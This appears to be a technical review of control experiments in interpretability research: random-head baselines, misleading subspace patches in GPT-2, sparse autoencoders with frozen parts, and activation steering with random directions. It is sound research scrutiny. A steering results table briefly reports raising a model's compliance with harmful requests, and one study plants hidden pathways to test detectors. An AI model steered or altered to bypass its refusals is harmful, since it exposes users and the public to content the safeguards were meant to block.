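The researchers then zeroed the selected heads. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 32 for the distance-based selections.

| Heads removed | With written reasoning | Answer only | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected with real activations | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Selected with random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The same number of random heads | 12 | 5 | 11 |

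With written reasoning, the heads selected using real activations did far more harm than random heads. But heads selected using only noise also reduced the score from 21 to 4. An exact paired test of 0 against 4 gives p = 0.125, so 32 problems are too few to separate the two selections. Dura and colleagues point out that ranking heads by their response to random activations tends to find heads sensitive to any disturbance. Many of the heads selected using real activations may be sensitive in the same way, which would explain much of the difference between their effect and that of random heads. The heads selected using real activations also matter for bare equations such as "14 + 312 =", so their role isn't limited to written reasoning.

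### Random heads in a study of human-like errors

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used random heads to support a claim about why language models make mistakes similar to people's. They asked questions about everyday situations, such as which direction a painting is in after someone turns around. People and models both did better when the object was a distant city, although the choice of object doesn't change the correct answer.

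To find the heads responsible in Gemma 4 12B, they patched in activations from altered versions of each question. Some alterations changed only the content, such as "painting" to "mountain", and others changed the relation, such as "North" to "South". They ranked the heads by the difference between the two effects and called the heads at one end content-sensitive and those at the other abstraction-sensitive. Then they zeroed the top k heads of each type and measured how well the model's answers still correlated with human accuracy. As a control, they zeroed k heads drawn at random from outside both groups, with five draws for each k.

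Removing content-sensitive heads reduced agreement with people by 0.21 more than removing random heads did, according to a regression across values of k. The difference was 0.12 when Studdiford and Lupyan combined results from 15 models. They also say that removing abstraction-sensitive heads did less harm than removing random ones, but the regression coefficients for the two are almost equal in Gemma 4 12B.

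The random heads match the selected ones only in number. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, and Huang's results suggest that the choice of layer alone can make a large difference. Removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the model's accuracy more than removing random heads did. A badly damaged model will probably agree less with people whatever the removed heads did, so general damage could explain part of the loss of agreement. A comparison with random sets of heads whose removal reduces accuracy by the same amount would test this.

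With only five draws, the ranking formula also can't give a p-value below 1/6 for any single k. The two groups come from opposite ends of one ranking, so together they contain 2k different heads, and the random sets must come from the rest. When k reaches a third of all heads, only one random set is possible, and beyond that there aren't enough heads left to draw k different ones. The comparison is therefore most useful at small k, where content-sensitive heads already did clear harm.

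### What the controls hold fixed

All these controls intervene at the same token positions as the experiments they accompany, but they differ in what else they match.

| Control | Number of components | Layer | Size of the change | Selection step | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, random heads | Yes | No | No | No | 1,000 |
| Huang, layer-matched heads | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1,000 |
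| Kousar and Zia, shuffled perturbation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed, as they tested every block | 10 per block |
| Dura and colleagues, random activations | Yes | No | No | Yes, with fewer candidates | 1 per head |
| Studdiford and Lupyan, random heads | Yes | No | No | No | 5 per k |

No control in the table matches the tested components in every respect, but some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Removing Huang's five heads might do so much harm because their outputs are large. A researcher could test this by adding shuffled versions of the changes that the removal causes. To match the selection step, a researcher could pick the five heads whose removal does the most harm on a different task and then test them on copying. Studdiford and Lupyan's abstraction-sensitive heads are already a control of this kind. They come from the same ranking as the content-sensitive heads, which makes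 them more informative than the random heads.

A more closely matched control isn't always better, because random heads and shuffled perturbations test different claims. Comparing a component with random heads shows whether it matters more than others, while shuffling its perturbation shows whether the damage depends on what the component computed. The most damaging of MambaVision-T's 12 blocks would rank first in a comparison with random blocks, but a shuffled version of its perturbation does just as much harm.

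## How patching a subspace can create the effect it measures

When researchers patch only one direction inside a layer, they combine parts of two activations into one that the model might never produce on any input. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the model's answer even when the layer plays almost no part in the task. They called this an interpretability illusion. Comparing the patch with patches along random directions does not reveal it.

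### Patching along one direction

Let h be a layer's activation on the prompt that receives the patch, s its activation on the source prompt, and v a vector of length 1. Patching along v gives

h′ = h + (v·s − v·h) v

The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v. The patch replaces v·h with v·s and leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged.

This can change the answer only if v has two properties. The two prompts must differ along v, or the term in brackets is zero, and moving along v must affect the output. A direction that the model really uses to represent a feature has both properties, but a direction can also get them from two unrelated sources. Makelov and colleagues combine two perpendicular directions of length 1:

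v = (n + r) / √2

Here n is causally disconnected, which means that the prompts differ along it but it doesn't affect later layers. The other direction, r, is dormant, which means that the prompts have the same value along it, but changing that value would change the output.

If the prompts differ by D along n, then v·s − v·h = D/√2, and the patch adds

(D/√2) v = (D/2) n + (D/2) r

Suppose the activations on two prompts differ by D along a direction n, which later layers ignore. Later layers do respond to an orthogonal direction r, but r is dormant and the prompts don't differ along it. Patching n or r alone therefore has no effect. Patching a direction v that lies between them, at an angle α to n, moves the activation along r by D cos α sin α, to a value it doesn't take on normal inputs. An equal mixture of n and r is the most effective because this shift is largest at 45 degrees.

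### A network with three hidden neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that multiplies its input x by (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden activations, (x, 0, x). It then multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is always x. The first neuron is disconnected because its output weight is 0, the second is dormant because its value is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

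The table shows what happens when one patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| Part patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two inputs differ by 4/√2 along the direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). This gives the second neuron a value of 2, which adds 4 to the output. The network behaves exactly as if the patch had replaced the signal, although the third neuron still has its original value of 1.

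The last two rows also suggest a way to detect the problem. The direction lies within the space of the first two neurons, yet patching that whole space has no effect. When patching a subspace has a much larger effect than patching a larger space that contains it, the smaller patch may have separated quantities that normally change together.

### An MLP layer in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the IOI task. To answer correctly, GPT-2 small must represent whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream and the name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but contributes little to the task.

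The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent, on this MLP's 3,072 hidden activations at the last token. They wanted patching the direction to make the model behave as if the names were in the source prompt's order. They also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both directions on names, places, objects and a sentence template that they had not used in training.

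They measured the share of the logit difference that a patch removes:

1 − (logit difference after patching) / (logit difference before patching)

A patch with no effect scores 0%, and a score above 100% means the model tends to prefer the wrong name. Another measure is how often the prediction flipped to that name.

They then removed the disconnected part of each direction. In the MLP, this is the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so they removed the part that does not affect where the three main name mover heads attend.

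| Patch | MLP: shift | MLP: flipped | Residual stream: shift | Residual stream: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction lost about 70% of its effect without its disconnected part, even though that part has no effect by itself. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The two parts of the direction had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the algebra predicts. The order of the names showed up much more clearly along the disconnected part.

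The residual-stream direction lost only about 9% of its effect, and other evidence supports it. It has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, which the researchers calculated separately, using the gradient. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal were also the only ones whose output along the residual-stream direction depended on the order of the names.

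Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is safer because it is a bottleneck. Everything that earlier layers have computed at that position passes through it. A path around the MLP carries the real signal, as the third neuron does in the small network.

Using more dimensions did not remove the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP shifted the logit difference by 62%. The researchers then split each of its directions into a disconnected part and the rest, and patched all 200 resulting directions as separate dimensions. The shift fell to 17%, although the patch now covered a larger space. The same procedure in the residual stream changed the shift only from 190% to 200%.

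### Why random directions do not reveal the illusion

The MLP direction would easily beat a random baseline. If the model responds linearly, patching along v changes the score by

(v·Δ)(v·g)

where Δ = s − h is the difference between the two activations and g is the gradient of the score. By the k/d rule, random directions in d dimensions average 1/d of Δ·g, the effect of patching the whole layer. When that effect is close to zero, individual random directions typically have an effect of about |Δ||g|/d in either direction.

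The best possible direction has an effect of

(|Δ||g| + Δ·g) / 2

Even if patching the whole layer does nothing, so that Δ·g = 0, patching the best direction still has an effect of |Δ||g|/2. This direction points halfway between Δ, which distinguishes the prompts, and g, which changes the output, so it is again a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions. Its effect is about d/2 times that of a typical random direction, or about 1,500 times in 3,072 dimensions. If the DAS direction, which shifted the logit difference by 46.7%, was close to the best one, a typical random direction would shift it by only about 0.03%.

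A test against random directions would therefore give the smallest possible p-value. The p-value would be correct, since the direction is extremely unusual, but that doesn't mean the model uses it. The random directions are also untrained, while DAS trained the one it found. A search through an MLP with random weights is a fairer comparison, and it also finds an effective direction.

The two controls in the table are more informative because they test how the patch produces its effect. Removing the disconnected part shows whether the effect depends on variation that normally doesn't affect later layers. Patching the whole component shows whether the effect remains when everything in the component changes together. This second control works only if the real signal travels outside the component. In the small network, patching all three neurons gives 5, the same output as patching the misleading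 direction, because the hidden layer also contains the real signal.

### Facts and rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect for facts in GPT-2 XL. They used 40 pairs of facts with the same relation, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in the MLP activations at the last token of the subject, so that patching it would replace one answer with the other. The patches often succeeded, but they stopped working when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

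This helps explain a puzzle about editing facts. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a fact by adding a simple matrix to an MLP's output matrix W:

W′ = W + p qᵀ

A rank-one edit adds the product of two vectors, pqᵀ, to a layer's weight matrix. For an activation x, this changes the layer's output by (q·x) p, so q determines how strongly x triggers the edit and p determines what the edit adds. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits work even in layers where the edited fact does not seem to be stored.

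Any patch along one direction of an MLP has an equivalent rank-one edit to the weights W. The patch adds (v·s − v·h) Wv to the layer's output. Adding pqᵀ to W adds the same vector to the output if p is that vector and q·h = 1. The edit also acts at every other token, which could change the result, but the researchers found negligible differences in practice.

They also tried the reverse, looking for an intervention on a single direction that would reproduce each ROME edit, and found a close match in layers 20 to 35. They scored each intervention by how far it raised the new answer's probability towards 1, and without the disconnected part every score was below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant direction, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. This is not a fault in the edit, because its purpose is to change the model.

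Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads from the stream, so its hidden activations vary with the information passing through. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the stream, so some change to the hidden activations will alter that information. Both are true even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task.

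### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, from the group that developed DAS, accept that the effect exists but object to calling it an "illusion". They see it as a result of how networks represent information across many neurons. They argue that activations vary across inputs within some region of activation space, and that this region can include directions the next layer ignores. They add that ordinary patches of single neurons involve such directions too.

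Wu and colleagues support this by applying the test for a disconnected part to the third neuron of the small network, which both sides consider a correct answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 using only the second part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject a correct direction.

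However, this result depends on the length of the vector. The remaining part has a length of 0.45, while the patch formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output exactly 5, and the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the vector. They say this would make the apparent illusion larger, but rescaling removes it.

Even after rescaling, the test is not useful in this network, because the misleading direction also gives 5. The network has a single output, so only one direction, (0, 2, 1), affects it. Any direction with an effect reduces to that one once its disconnected part is removed. In GPT-2 small's MLP, 768 dimensions remain after this step, so the test can separate good directions from bad ones.

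The objection about the choice of basis is harder to answer. The three neurons are only one set of axes for the hidden layer. One can rotate the axes so that the hidden activations become (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights become (1.41, 0, 1.73). The output is still x, but the "misleading" direction is now the first axis and carries the signal. The second axis is disconnected, the third is dormant, and the original third neuron is a mixture of those two. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, where the input appears in more than one place. They see no reason to call one description true and the other an illusion.

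Makelov and colleagues had already described such a rotation in their paper. They agree that the labels are arbitrary in the small network but argue that the same isn't true of GPT-2. There, the real signal is in the residual stream and the misleading direction is in an MLP, so the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They consider components meaningful units because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs.

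They also considered whether the MLP contains two real signals that cancel out. They think this is unlikely, partly because every MLP between two communicating components should contain a similar direction, and it would be surprising if all of them took part in the task. But they concede that a true mechanistic explanation is hard to define, so their argument doesn't rule it out.

Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of predictions, although the model was right 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, and contrast it with rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. They also point out that a large percentage change in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the prediction stays the same.

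The shift in the IOI experiment was not trivial in this way. The average logit difference was about 3.3, so a 46.7% shift lowers the odds for the correct name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component shouldn't be expected to flip the answer, because four heads write the signal and three others read it. Still, a researcher who required a high rate of flipped predictions would have rejected this MLP direction, so the example is better evidence that partial effects can mislead than that strong ones can.

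The criticism of the facts experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model output the other answer, and Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design. The experiment shows that a patch can succeed without locating a fact, but it is weaker evidence that DAS would mislead a researcher who trained on many facts and tested on new ones.

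Atticus Geiger, a developer of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper. The conference version keeps the original's main claims.

### Patches that push activations outside their normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat the dormant pathway as one case of a broader problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that several common interventions, including DAS and patches based on a difference of means, move activations away from the values they normally take. Christopher Potts, another author of the reply, also co-wrote this paper.

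Grant and colleagues call the change harmless if it has no effect on later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. They show how a difference of means, the usual way to compute a steering vector, can activate such a pathway. Suppose a network's activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One hidden unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for all four natural activations.

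Adding the difference to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output rises to 0.5. The network now classifies the input as A, entirely because of a unit that no real example of A activates. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation also produces the answer A, but through a unit that real examples of A do activate.

Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the patch is used to claim. A patch that works through a hidden pathway is still good evidence that patching can control the model, but it is poor evidence of how the model normally does the task. They reduced the problem by adding a penalty to DAS for moving activations away from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced it without lowering the success rate. But they had no general method for telling pernicious changes from harmless ones.

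Patching a whole component doesn't fully isolate its effect either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the standard estimate also includes interactions, which reflect how much the component's effect depends on the state of other components.

One way to look for pernicious patches is to measure how far the patched activation is from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2 and counts a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score. This threshold of 2 seems far too low for high-dimensional activations. If activations follow a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, a typical unpatched activation has a distance of about √768, or 28, so the library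 would flag nearly every patch and label most of the effective ones pernicious.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested such detectors on models for which they knew the right answer. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway was inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. After each intervention, they switched the pathways off to see whether its effect depended on them.

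They then trained DAS on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and choosing between "is" and "are". The table gives the share of successful DAS patches in which the planted pathways supplied more than half the margin between the two answers. It covers the three types of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range.

| Model | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
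| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS therefore often selects a hidden pathway when one is available. It also had a success rate of 87% to 91% on the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, so a high success rate doesn't rule out the problem. These patches were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended patching. A bottleneck prevents the signal from going around the patch, but the patch can still activate dormant units in later layers.

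Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect patches that depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, successful patches of this kind tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were, at least by the two simplest measures. Liu and Chen had better results when they forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and checked how much of the effect disappeared. This test worked well for the three types of pathway in the table but was unreliable for a fourth, in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

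A penalty on unusual activity in later layers also helped, though they tried it only in GPT-2 small. On the pronoun task, it reduced the share of successes due to planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the real signal, the penalty made false successes on this task less common, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from the planted pathways.

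Researchers still disagree mainly about how often this happens in ordinary models, and what to call it when it does. Liu and Chen found that in the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B on the "is" or "are" task. When they excluded the strongest direction in the activations and the one DAS had already found, 49 of the 154 successes depended on such neurons.

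These low rates apply only to hidden pathways that push neurons out of their normal range. On planted pathways, the same test caught 80% to 94% of the wrong successes when neurons left that range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. Liu and Chen also patched only the residual stream, so their results don't show how common misleading directions are inside MLPs, where Makelov and colleagues found theirs.

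## Random components combined with trained parts

A random component can have a large effect when it is combined with trained parts. In several experiments, researchers replaced part of a model or method with random numbers, trained the parts around it, and recovered much of the original result. Comparing a trained component with a random one is therefore fair only if the parts around each get the same training.

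### A direction in a random MLP

The misleading direction in GPT-2 small's MLP is one example. Makelov and colleagues wanted to be sure that the MLP in layer 8 didn't have a real role in the IOI task, so they made a second MLP with random weights and biases, scaled so that its outputs had the same length as the real MLP's. They ran it beside the real MLP because replacing the real one might have made the model produce nonsense. They then used DAS to train a direction in the random MLP's hidden activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output.

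In the real MLP, the DAS direction had reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. The direction in the random MLP reduced it by more.

The researchers trained only this direction, but the attention heads before and after the MLP came from the trained model. A random MLP can read and alter the signal passing between those heads because a random output matrix can almost always write in every direction of the residual stream. The direction's existence therefore depends more on where the MLP is in the model than on what the MLP has learned.

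### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

DAS tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must output "true" if the items match within both pairs or within neither. One algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. If the network works this way, some part of its activations should hold the result for the first pair.

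To test this, a researcher runs the network on an input in which both pairs are equal and replaces that part of the activations with its value on an input in which the first pair is unequal. The algorithm outputs "false" after the same change, so the network should too. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps on held-out inputs after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

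The part to be swapped need not be a group of neurons. The researcher can first apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, then swap some of the resulting numbers and reverse the map. In DAS, the map is linear and amounts to choosing new axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some map gives a perfect match, under five assumptions:

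- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
- The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

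The proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from them, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs, and store it in one number while keeping all other information in the remaining numbers. Swapping that number between two inputs usually creates a combination that no real input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any activation, including one that gives the required answer, so the map itself can carry out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map or that the map will work on new inputs.

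A network with random weights can't perform the task, so the fifth assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. Even so, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA above 80% on the equality task in a small random network, using reversible neural networks as maps. Guessing would give about 50%. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI, with the order of the names as the algorithm's variable. The IIA was 100% at every size when the weights were random.

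By this measure, the two smallest models, which never learned the task, matched the algorithm better before training than after full training.

A random model can score this well because the test includes only runs with a swap. Without a swap, applying an invertible map and then reversing it changes nothing, so the model is as bad at the task as before.

By contrast, linear maps came close to a perfect match in the 410-million-parameter model only after full training. The match roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which began to rise around training step 3,000. A flexible map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout. In the trained equality network, the IIA of linear maps dropped sharply in the third layer. This drop disappeared with the flexible map, which therefore gave no evidence about where the network makes the variable easy to read.

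### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to break a model's activations into interpretable pieces. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where each d is a direction, and most of the strengths z are zero for any given input. An encoder calculates the strengths, and a decoder stores the directions. The numbered entries, each with its own direction and strength, are called latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept.

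Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time in the results below. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions were random and only the encoder was trained. In the frozen-encoder version, the pattern each latent responds to was random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder were trained. In the soft-frozen decoder version, the decoder directions started random and were trained, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

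The causal editing test uses facts about cities. For example, it replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and converts the result back into an activation. A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others. The test trains a mask to choose which latents to replace, so even a frozen SAE benefits from this additional training.

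| SAE version | Share of variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.641 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.562 |

An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves every other fact but doesn't change the target fact, so the raw editing scores make the differences between versions look smaller than they are. The frozen encoder achieved 64% of the trained SAE's improvement over that baseline, and the frozen decoder achieved 28%. In the other two layers that the researchers tested, one of them in Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained one. A random version can easily match a trained one in those layers because neither has much effect.

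The paper's summary compares 0.73 with 0.72 for causal editing, but the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than the other two. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting directions having a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10^−315. But a direction doesn't need to start that close for training to make it useful. If a starting direction u is perpendicular to a feature f, training can move it to 0.8u + 0.6f, which satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for typical random directions in this space.

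The scores fit this explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. With no movement allowed, it was 0.562. Across all their models and types of SAE, the fully trained version edited significantly better than frozen versions in 20 of 30 comparisons, although each comparison had only three training runs per version.

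The random versions also did well on a test that selects the one latent most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and uses it to detect that concept. The fully trained SAE was 72% accurate, the frozen decoder 67% and the frozen encoder 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. This test also keeps the best of many candidates, and among tens of thousands of random latents, some will track the concept by chance.

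### Random directions with learned strengths

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every activation. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + (c·h + b) d

The direction d is fixed, but the vector c and the number b are trained separately for each layer, so the strength and sign of the push along d can vary from word to word. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained about 100,000 numbers this way with only ten example responses per task.

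One study compared steering with random directions to steering with directions taken from probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept in the activations. The steering strengths were learned in both cases. On 11 tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 31.8 without steering, 86.5 with probe directions and 72.4 with random ones, so random directions gave about three-quarters of the improvement that probe directions did. Even steering only the first coordinate of the residual stream in each layer gave 64.0.

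Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives improvements in percentage points over the unsteered model, averaged over four models. The last column gives the extra improvement from using learned strengths instead of a fixed strength with probe directions.

| Task | Probe direction | Random direction | Benefit of learned strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 88.8 | 90.3 | 35.3 |
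| Step-by-step arithmetic | 52.0 | 50.0 | 34.0 |
| Translation | 47.3 | 55.8 | 21.8 |
| Truthful answers | 57.0 | 55.5 | 21.0 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 71.5 | 26.8 | 18.3 |
| Adding a short summary | 33.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Writing C++ code | 62.3 | 62.3 | 5.5 |
| Following instructions | 22.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 76.5 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 33.5 | 31.5 | −0.5 |
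| Elaborate vocabulary | 70.3 | 7.0 | −4.8 |

Random directions did about as well as probe directions on the four tasks where learned strengths helped most. They did far worse on most of the others, though C++ code and refusals were exceptions. Perhaps some tasks depend mainly on when the model is steered, and others on the direction used. The results also varied widely between models, so small differences in the table mean little.

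Learned strengths can make random directions effective by setting the sign of each push. At a fixed strength, a random direction is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so the effects from different layers partly cancel. If training sets the helpful sign in every layer, the effects add up. With 28 layers and equal strengths, the linear estimate gives a total about four times as large as the typical total with random signs. Training can also make the pushes larger and change their signs from word to word.

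### Giving the control the same search

The steering results show how much the choice of control matters. Most of the improvement came from the learned strengths. Probe directions with learned strengths scored 86.5, only 14.1 points more than random directions with learned strengths. Comparing them instead with random directions at a fixed strength, which scored 32.0, would have given a difference of 54.5 points and suggested that the probe directions were responsible for nearly all of the improvement.

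A control should therefore receive the same search as the component it is compared with. Both need the same training data and the same number of trainable parameters, and if the researcher keeps the best of several runs for one, the other should get the same number of runs. The table below applies this to the four experiments. Its last column gives an estimate of the score expected from guessing or from a method with no effect.

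| Experiment | Random part | Trained part | Original | Random version | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching an MLP in GPT-2 small | MLP weights | Direction, and the rest of the model | 46.7% | More than 46.7% | 0% |
| Matching an algorithm in Pythia | All model weights | Alignment map | About 100% | 100% | About 50% |
| Editing facts with an SAE | Decoder directions | Encoder and mask | 0.720 | 0.562 | About 0.5 |
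| Steering Qwen2.5-7B | Steering directions | Strengths | 86.5 | 72.4 | 31.8 |

The search must also run for long enough. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the random 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the map's loss barely changed between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. If they had stopped at step 5,000, they might have concluded that no map could match the random model to the algorithm. They also found no good map for one of five further training runs of the largest model, and suspect they had not tuned the map's training well enough. So when a random control fails, the failure is weak evidence unless the researcher has tried to make the control succeed.

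### When a random version scores well

Random components can preserve a lot of real information, so a random version's high score does not show that the trained method has learned nothing. A random square matrix is almost always invertible, so multiplying activations by one almost never destroys information. Even one random direction can be informative. Suppose a model's average activations with and without some concept are a distance D apart, and S is the total spread of activations around those averages over all d dimensions. Along a random direction, the averages are typically D/√d apart and the spread is about S/√d. The ratio is still about D/S, so a random direction can separate the two groups if D is large compared with S.

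Hsu and colleagues projected Qwen2.5-7B's activations onto a random direction in each layer and trained a simple classifier on the resulting number. It detected the tasks' concepts with an average accuracy of 66%, and 92% in the best layer for each task. Choosing the best of 28 layers inflates the second figure, but pure guessing on 100 test prompts would reach only about 60% with the same selection. Probe directions averaged 96% across layers, so they contained much more information.

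A good score for a random version can therefore mean the measure is lenient. If a test checks only whether some part of an SAE can detect sentiment, a random SAE passes because the activations contain information about sentiment. A trained SAE may have learned something better that the test doesn't measure. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as evidence that SAEs don't work.

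Held-out data can help tell these possibilities apart if it differs from the training data in the right way. Sutter and colleagues' original IOI test used new sentences but reused the names from training. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer match the random 410-million-parameter model to the algorithm, even with a flexible map. The trained model still matched perfectly with a flexible map and fairly well with a linear one. Much of the random model's success evidently depended on the names used in training.

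Some misleading results persist on held-out data. The DAS direction in GPT-2 small's real MLP worked on new sentences because it uses a signal that the trained heads do send. The random steering directions also improved scores on held-out prompts. These directions do control the model, but that is weak evidence of what they mean.

Restricting the map can also help. Linear maps separated trained from untrained Pythia models much better than flexible ones did, but they would miss a variable the model represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map that might miss a variable and a complex one that might find one that isn't there. Linear maps may also learn part of the task, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Even a single direction, about the simplest map possible, was enough for DAS to succeed in the random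 MLP, because the surrounding model was trained.

It is more informative to vary the map's capacity and find how much each network needs. For the largest Pythia model, a map with one or two layers reached a perfect match later in the model's training, while the untrained model needed a larger map. Researchers can also train the same map to match arbitrary labels. If it does that equally well, its success on the real variable may be memorisation.

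Makelov and colleagues tested how easily a single direction overfits by training DAS on sentences with only two names. The learned direction worked better on those names than on others, but in most layers away from layer 8 its effect was small even on the training sentences. Unlike a flexible map, a single direction apparently has too little capacity to produce a large effect by memorising its training data.

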